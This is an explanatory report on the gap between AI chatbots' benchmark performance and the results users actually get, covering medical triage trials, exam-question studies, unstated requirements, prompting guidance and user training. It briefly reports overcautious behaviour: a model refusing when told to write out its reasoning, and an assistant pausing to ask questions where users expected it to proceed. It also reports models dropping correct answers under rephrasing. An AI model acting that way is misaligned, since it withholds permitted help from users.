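Bean and colleagues ran their experiment in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems ranging from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. They agreed on the right level of care for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

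The researchers assigned 1,298 adults at random to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a level of care for up to two scenarios and named the conditions that had led to their choice. Each group supplied 600 responses. The named conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

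When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 per cent.

People using a chatbot that could nearly always name a relevant condition did no better at choosing the level of care than the control group, who used their usual sources. The control group was significantly better at naming a relevant condition, with odds of success 1.76 times as high.

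The gap was about 60 points for naming a condition but only about 12 for choosing the level of care, partly because the models themselves chose the right level little more than half the time. Many of the errors about the level of care would have remained even with a complete prompt.

### Where the right answers were lost

A right answer could be lost because the user left out information, the model misread what the user wrote, or the user did not adopt a correct suggestion. Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which gives a rough idea of where the losses occurred.

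| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the rate fell by about 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, then by at least 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. So the larger drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

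To study the earlier loss, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users added more symptoms later in only seven of these, sometimes because the model had asked. Adam Mahdi, who runs the laboratory behind the study, told Science News that people tend to give information slowly instead of all at once. Splitting up a request can lower accuracy even if the user eventually provides every fact.

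Models also misread messages that contained useful information. In two conversations, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, it first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. One model recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

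Participants often failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Someone who listed every suggestion would have been right about twice as often, because the scoring did not penalize wrong conditions. Some of the measured loss may therefore reflect participants' reasonable decision to name only one condition.

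Better prompts could prevent only some of these losses. A fuller first message would help when the user has left out a symptom, but only if they know it matters. It might also make some misreadings less likely, but it would not help the user choose between three plausible conditions on a list. The assistant would have to explain which condition fits best and what would rule out the others.

The experiment also differs from real illness because participants read about the symptoms instead of feeling them, and had to sort through irrelevant details about the patient's life in each scenario. A person in severe pain might leave out less, or be too distressed to describe it well.

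### Exams and simulated patients

The usual tests of medical chatbots would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored more than 80 per cent on the questions matched to a scenario, while the people using it were right less than 20 per cent of the time.

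The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient without medical knowledge in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people. They also behaved much more uniformly, choosing the right level of care in either all ten attempts or none for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. They named the right conditions most often in different scenarios than people did. These differences are a reason to be cautious about other experiments with simulated users, including the one in which Laban and colleagues split instructions across several turns.

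### Are newer models better at this?

All three models in the experiment are now well out of date, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with current ones. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial sponsored by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants. According to Veeva, which republishes trial records, one group used the Chinese assistant DeepSeek and the other used a search engine. The trial could provide a valuable comparison, but its results do not seem to be public yet.

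Newer models know more medicine, but this may not help much if the main problem is communication. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) examined how models respond when the first message is incomplete. In July 2026, they gave four scripted cases to three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. One case began "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". Later messages revealed that the patient had diabetes, had skipped insulin and was breathing abnormally, which together suggest a dangerous complication.

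In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Most first replies also included several relevant questions, but a patient who stopped reading at the advice would miss them. In the vomiting case, no first reply included a question about long-term illness or regular medicines.

Adding an instruction to ask questions before giving advice reduced the count from 9 to 0. The patient's messages stayed the same, so a developer could fix the order of questions and advice without any effort from the user. Getting the models to ask the right question was harder. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply.

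The researchers wrote these cases with misleading openings, ran each one once per model and condition, and used no human participants. The results show that models in mid-2026 could still give advice too early, but not how often this happens to real patients. Early advice is not always harmful, especially when it comes with a list of danger signs.

Newer models can also handle missing facts by giving conditional advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that, in four emergency cases, 60 per cent of free-text answers told the patient to seek more urgent care if a further check or symptom pointed to danger. This advice is sensible for someone who can carry out the check, but it cannot get full credit on a test that accepts only one level of care.

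### The same gap on exam questions

Medicine is a demanding case because patients may not know which facts matter. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) looked for a similar gap on ordinary exam questions, where participants had all the facts on their screens. They recruited 650 people in the US and used 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral scenarios. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with the help of GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The researchers prevented participants from copying and pasting the questions, because people with a question in mind usually have no text to copy.

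Each model also answered every question 50 times in free text, without a user. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The figures for people come from those who could consult the model immediately.

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99 | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| High school mathematics | 85 | 70 | 64 | 62 |
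| College mathematics | 73 | 52 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 97 | 84 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 72 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

GPT-4o led Llama by an average of about 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only 9 when people used them. Someone who chose between the two on benchmark scores would have expected a much larger benefit than users got. People still gained a lot from GPT-4o in most subjects. In high school mathematics, those in the GPT-4o group scored 41 per cent without it.

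A published benchmark score can also be too low. MMLU is commonly run by showing the model a few solved examples and requiring a single-letter answer. GPT-4o scored 49 per cent in high school mathematics this way, while people using it scored 70 per cent and the model scored 85 per cent when answering in free text. Across all subjects and both models, the free-text score differed from people's results by 10 points on average, and the single-letter score by 21.

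A map of failures by subject, based on benchmark results, would have stayed fairly accurate for users. GPT-4o's two best subjects were the same on the benchmark and with users, and college mathematics was near the bottom both times. The clearest exception was moral scenarios, which rose from last on the benchmark to third with users. Predictions for individual questions based on the benchmark were much less accurate. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45, whereas Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been about 0.9 if users' accuracy had matched the model's.

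One reason is that in only 34 per cent of conversations did the user follow the benchmark's pattern by asking nearly the original question and then submitting the model's answer. To see what went wrong in the others, the researchers took questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts and examined more than 300 conversations in which users still got them wrong. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 36 per cent of these conversations, a wrong one in 21 per cent and no clear answer in 43 per cent. In 69 per cent, the user's first substantive message was not a close rewording of the question. Often it was a related question that left out something essential, such as a number in a mathematics problem.

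Missing or altered information therefore seems to have caused more of these failures than users rejecting right answers did. In the medical experiment, by contrast, the model had mentioned a relevant condition in at least about half of the failed cases. The difference makes sense because a mathematics answer is usually a single value, while a chatbot may offer a patient several possible diagnoses.

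Users also corrected the models. On questions that a model almost always got wrong alone but a user got right, the model gave the right answer in nearly half of the conversations. A user's own way of asking can therefore help, but with GPT-4o it hurt more often. Users did worse than that model on 57 per cent of questions and better on 15 per cent.

### Requirements that nobody states

Laban and colleagues point out that linguists have identified underspecification, or leaving things unsaid, as a common feature of human language. For example, someone who asks for a week's itinerary in China in July may expect a warning about the weather or a reminder about visas without asking for either.

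Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models fill such gaps. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and they checked whether the answers also met the other ten. They counted a model as meeting an unstated requirement if more than 98 per cent of its answers did so.

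The models guessed 41.1 per cent of the unstated requirements. They guessed 70.7 per cent of those about format, such as beginning with a summary, but 22.9 per cent of those that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning about the weather. The overall figure depends on which requirements the researchers chose, and the threshold is strict, since a model that met a requirement nine times in ten would not count. The pattern is still bad for users, because they can easily see that a summary is missing but may not realize they need a visa if the model doesn't mention it.

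The guesses were also unstable. The rate at which a model met a requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across prompts that left the requirement unstated, more than twice the figure for prompts that stated it. Many of these prompts also differed in their other requirements, so this does not measure prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. It shows that a model's default behavior can change when a user adds something that seems unrelated.

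Models' default behaviour also changed between versions. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, the rate at which the model met an unstated requirement fell by more than 20 per cent in 5.9 per cent of cases, almost twice as often as when the requirement was stated. One update to GPT-4o made it 48 per cent less likely to produce text that readers could skim. Someone who relied on it to do so without being asked would have got worse answers from the same prompt.

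Stating every requirement in the prompt only partly solves the problem. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met a requirement 98.7 per cent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the rate fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o, so an average answer missed about three of them. Newer models can probably follow longer lists, but a user would still have to think of 19 things to ask for.

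Yang and colleagues consider the problem less serious for individual users than for companies, because a person needs only one satisfactory answer and can ask again. Asking again helps only when the user can see what is missing. A traveller who has never heard of a visa requirement has no reason to ask again if the answer omits it.

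## Does guidance on phrasing and context help users?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish advice on writing prompts. Most of it asks users to do one of four things:

- use a particular wording or trick, such as telling the assistant that it is an expert
- supply the relevant facts and explain the purpose of the request
- manage the conversation, for example by starting a new chat
- ask again in other words if the answer looks doubtful

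The advice to supply facts has the best support and should stay useful the longest. Prompting tricks have the weakest evidence behind them, and some older ones now make answers worse.

### Wordings and tricks

A prompting trick is worth teaching only if it works beyond the task and model it was discovered on. *The language of prompting* tested this in 2023 by varying the grammar of prompts and swapping single words for synonyms. In one test, models judged whether film reviews were positive, using prompts such as "Do you find this movie review positive?" The table shows how accurate OPT-1.3B, a small open model, was on two collections of reviews when another word replaced "review" in the prompt. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

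| Word in the prompt | First collection (SST) | Second collection (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | 87.5% | 60.5% |
| Commentary | 86.4% | 60.2% |
| Critique | 85.7% | 58.9% |
| Evaluation | 89.9% | 52.3% |
| Review | 87.9% | 56.9% |

"Evaluation" was the best word for one dataset and the worst for the other, although the task was the same. A larger model, OPT-30B, scored 16 points higher with "may" than with "might" on the first dataset, but slightly lower on the second. The researchers conclude that prompts transfer poorly between datasets, and even more poorly between models.

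These models are far older than today's assistants. A version of OPT-30B that Meta had trained to follow instructions was much less sensitive to wording, scoring between 92 and 93 per cent on the first collection with each of the five words. However, its training had included both collections, so it might have been more sensitive on unfamiliar material.

Newer research on politeness gives similarly inconsistent results. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) found that rude prompts did better on multiple-choice questions. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared five levels of politeness in three languages and found that the effect depended on the model and the language. Llama was the most sensitive to tone, while GPT was more robust to hostile prompts.

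Some of these differences may be due to chance. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) put 570 questions to GPT-4o ten times in each tone. Average accuracy was between 88.5 and 88.7 per cent for polite, very polite and sycophantic prompts. Single runs of the very polite version ranged from 87.7 to 89.8 per cent, so a researcher who ran each tone once could have found "polite" ahead of "very polite" by 1.9 points or behind it by 1.6. The result suggests that extra courtesy makes no difference to GPT-4o's average accuracy, but it does not refute *Mind Your Tone*, because none of these three tones is rude.

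Telling a model that it is an expert can help or hurt. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested such instructions on six models. Every version lowered accuracy on MMLU's exam questions, and the shortest did the least harm. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests that a judge scores out of 10, long personas raised scores in five of eight categories. Scores rose most for extracting information from text, by 0.65 points, but fell by the same amount for coding. The paper's explanation, that personas interfere with knowledge the model gained in early training, does not fit well with a gain of 0.60 points on science questions, which also require knowledge. MT-Bench has only ten requests in each category, so some of these changes may be noise.

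The companies' advice on personas differs too. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends giving Claude a role, even in a single sentence. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model sometimes ignores other instructions in order to stay in character.

Some prompting tricks that used to work have become counterproductive. Asking a model to think step by step made many older models more accurate, but *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) repeats advice to avoid this with reasoning models because it may hinder them. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns developers that telling the model to write out its internal reasoning can trigger a refusal, and that detailed instructions written for earlier models can make the output worse.

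Long, elaborate prompts may also be going out of fashion. Tom's Guide's *You're prompting Gemini 3 wrong according to Google's new user guide* contrasts years of advice to be extremely detailed with Google's request for concise, direct prompts. Prompting tips would therefore need retesting with every new model, which few chatbot users could do.

### Facts and purpose

The three companies agree much more closely about supplying facts. In an example from OpenAI's *Prompting fundamentals* (2026), a user planning a trip to Prague adds that they are travelling with a two-year-old who loves trains and want to use public transport as much as possible. In Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a user's router has a slowly blinking yellow light, and the model gives generic advice until the user pastes in the router's troubleshooting guide, which includes the meaning of that light.

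Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for an instruction. Instead of writing "NEVER use ellipses", the user can explain that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. With this explanation, the model can also avoid other things that sound bad aloud, such as tables, without a separate instruction for each.

These pages give examples but no measurements. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) provides independent support, concluding that a simple prompt structure can get users better answers in fewer exchanges. Chang and colleagues' experiment also supports the advice, since many of the failed conversations began with a question that left out something essential.

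This advice should remain useful as models improve, because even a more intelligent assistant can't know that the traveller's child is two unless the user mentions it. It may even become more important. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* describes Fable as the first model where the quality of the work depends mainly on how well the user can clarify what is unknown. That is one person's impression of their own company's product, but it is plausible, since a model that makes few other mistakes will fail mostly because of what it was not told.

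It is hard to know which facts to include. Anthropic suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task to see if they could follow it. This should catch an ambiguous instruction, but a colleague without medical training would not notice that a patient had left out an important symptom. Adding everything is not a good solution either, because OpenAI warns that too much extra information can make an answer less helpful, and models miss more requirements when a prompt lists many.

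### Managing the conversation

Official advice fits the evidence less well here. OpenAI's *Prompting* (2025), last updated in September 2026, tells users whose first answer isn't right to "clarify or adjust mid-conversation rather than starting over". Laban and colleagues' results suggest that starting over works better, at least for tasks with a right answer. GPT-4o did better with all the facts in one opening message than with the same facts repeated at the end of a conversation.

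Someone who wants a friendlier email can ask for one in the same chat, but someone who has changed the requirements for a spreadsheet formula three times would do better to put the final requirements into a new chat. OpenAI may have seen better results with newer models, which Laban and colleagues did not test, but its page gives no figures.

A user could ask the assistant to list the requirements before starting again. The user would need to check the list, because it may include assumptions the assistant made earlier that the user never agreed to.

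OpenAI also advises people to break big tasks into smaller steps, as does Google's *Tips to write prompts for Gemini*. This need not conflict with putting everything into one message, provided each request contains the facts it needs. A person organizing a conference, for example, can ask for a budget first and a programme later. The losses that Laban and colleagues measured came from facts about a single job arriving after the model had started on it.

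For long documents, Anthropic and Google both recommend putting the document first and the question at the end. Anthropic also suggests asking the model to quote the relevant passages before it does the task. Researchers have proposed a similar step for when the length of the input alone makes the model perform worse.

This kind of advice may become outdated sooner than the advice about facts, because developers can train models to handle long conversations and documents better. In the meantime, following it takes users little effort.

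### Asking again in other words

Google tells users who are unhappy with an answer to rephrase the question, because different wordings with the same meaning often get different responses. Rephrasing can also help users catch errors in an answer that looks fine. If two wordings get different answers, at least one of the answers is probably wrong.

Suppose a user has 100 questions. The assistant gets 70 right in every wording, and gives the same wrong answer to 10 in every wording. On the other 20, each new wording has an even chance of getting the right answer, and no two wrong answers match. A user who asks each question in two wordings can expect these results:

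| | Questions | First answer right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two answers agree | 85 | 75 | 88% |
| The two answers differ | 15 | 5 | 33% |

A user who asked the question only one way would know just that 80 per cent of the chatbot's answers are right. If a second wording produces a different answer, the chance that the first is right falls to 33 per cent, which is a good reason to check another source. If the two answers agree, the chance rises only to 88 per cent.

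A user who asked each question in five wordings would catch nearly all of the 20 unstable questions but none of the 10 consistent errors, so the answers that agreed every time would still be right only 88 per cent of the time. The check could become even less useful with newer models if developers make answers steadier without making them more accurate.

A user who asks a question again in different words should include the same facts and start a new chat. In the same chat, the model may repeat its first answer, or treat the new question as an objection and abandon a correct answer.

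People don't always act on a contradiction, even when they see it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions with the help of prepared answers from an assistant. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share only about half.

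Participants accepted 83.3 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, and 69.7 per cent when it contradicted itself. Contradictions helped, but participants still accepted most of the wrong answers. The comparison is imperfect because only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and those three questions may have differed in other ways. A contradiction between two separate answers might be easier to spot than one inside a paragraph.

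Agreement between repeated answers can also do harm. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people talked through their reasoning as they used ChatGPT, and one reason they gave for becoming more confident was that it gave the same answer several times. If a chatbot consistently makes the same error, a user who follows the advice to ask again will become more convinced of it.

Checking a source avoids this problem because the source does not depend on the model. In the larger experiment, people who opened at least one link beside a wrong answer got 37.0 per cent of those questions right, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but opened none. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link.

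### Does training people help?

Koyuturk, Theophilou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines*, trained 107 people aged 18 to 32 who had hardly used ChatGPT. They first tried three times to get ChatGPT to act as a personal teacher and explain the threats from social media. Each participant then learned one of three sets of prompting guidelines and tried three more times.

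| Guidelines | People | Example of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers for this task | 20 | Describe the conversation as a sequence of steps |
| Taken from a published catalogue of prompts | 57 | Have the chatbot ask you questions |
| Written by ChatGPT | 30 | Give one instruction at a time |

Both the prompts and the conversations improved moderately after the training. The improvement did not differ significantly between the three sets of guidelines, one of which ChatGPT had written.

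Practice alone could explain the improvement, because everyone had already done the same task three times and there was no untrained group for comparison. It would also explain why the choice of guidelines made no difference. The results therefore don't show that any sensible guidance works. The experiment could also easily have missed a real difference between the guidelines, because they overlapped and one group had only 20 people.

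The scores are also weak evidence of accuracy, because nobody checked whether what ChatGPT taught was true. A prompt counted as successful if it had features such as a clear definition of the task, and a conversation counted as successful if it had features such as staying on topic. GPT-4o did most of the scoring, and it matched the human labels 73 per cent of the time on average.

*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) examined 214 educational chatbots that teachers built after a course on prompting. The course included a template with slots for background information, such as the students' level and subject, and 90 per cent of the chatbots' prompts contained this information. Only 31 per cent included a worked example, which the course also taught but the template had no slot for. The teachers also left blanks unfilled in 13 per cent of prompts. People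 seem more likely to include something if a template has a slot for it than if they are only taught to include it, although background information may also be easier to write than a worked example.

Kim and colleagues' smaller study did look at correctness. After participants had answered three questions with ChatGPT, they retried them with a list of suggested follow-ups, such as "Explain step by step" and "I think you are wrong. Try again". They kept their final answer in 44 of 47 cases. The other three changed from wrong to right, and in two of those, ChatGPT had simply given the right answer the second time. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. With so few people, this is only a hint that follow-up prompts may increase confidence more than accuracy.

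To test training convincingly, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to practise without guidance, give everyone new tasks, and mark the final results for correctness. They would also need to repeat the test after a few months, ideally with a newer model.

### Letting the assistant do more of the work

The teachers' template suggests that a company could instead build the guidance into its product. The assistant could ask for any missing fact it needs, so the user would not have to remember a lesson. The company could also update this behaviour with each new model.

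According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the user's answer could materially change the result. But it may stop to ask when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on, so OpenAI gives developers sample instructions to make it ask less often.

A simple rule can help decide when a question is worth asking:

q × L > c

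Here q is the chance that the user's reply will prevent a bad answer, L is the loss from a bad answer, and c is the burden of replying. If a reply takes 15 seconds and a bad answer wastes ten minutes, the question is worth asking when q is above 2.5 per cent. The assistant should usually write a limerick without asking, since a bad one wastes only a few seconds, but it should nearly always ask a question before answering someone with chest pain.

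The best evidence that a developer can change this behaviour comes from Hua and colleagues' medical cases, where an added instruction got models to ask questions before giving advice, though they didn't always ask the right ones. Users can also ask a chatbot to question them. Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* suggests asking Claude to interview you about anything ambiguous, one question at a time. But people who don't realize they have left something out are unlikely to ask for this.

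Automatic prompt rewriting requires even less from the user, but the evidence for it is more mixed. Xie and colleagues' system helped with programming but not with creative writing, and no system can supply a fact that only the user knows. Rewriting is better suited to tidying the form of a request, and the assistant should let the user see the new version in case the meaning has changed.

### A sample notice

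When the assistant can't fix a problem itself, it can warn the user. A useful warning names the task, the conditions under which the assistant tends to fail, and something the user can do about it. It should appear when those conditions arise in the conversation. The sample below uses Laban and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1, now an old model, so a company would need to measure new figures for each assistant.

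> In tests, this assistant got about 93 out of 100 database queries right when the whole request was in one message, but only about 46 out of 100 when the details came over several messages. You have added details during this chat, so you should get a more reliable query if you start a new chat and put all your requirements in one message. Before you use the query, you can test it on a small table where you already know the right result.
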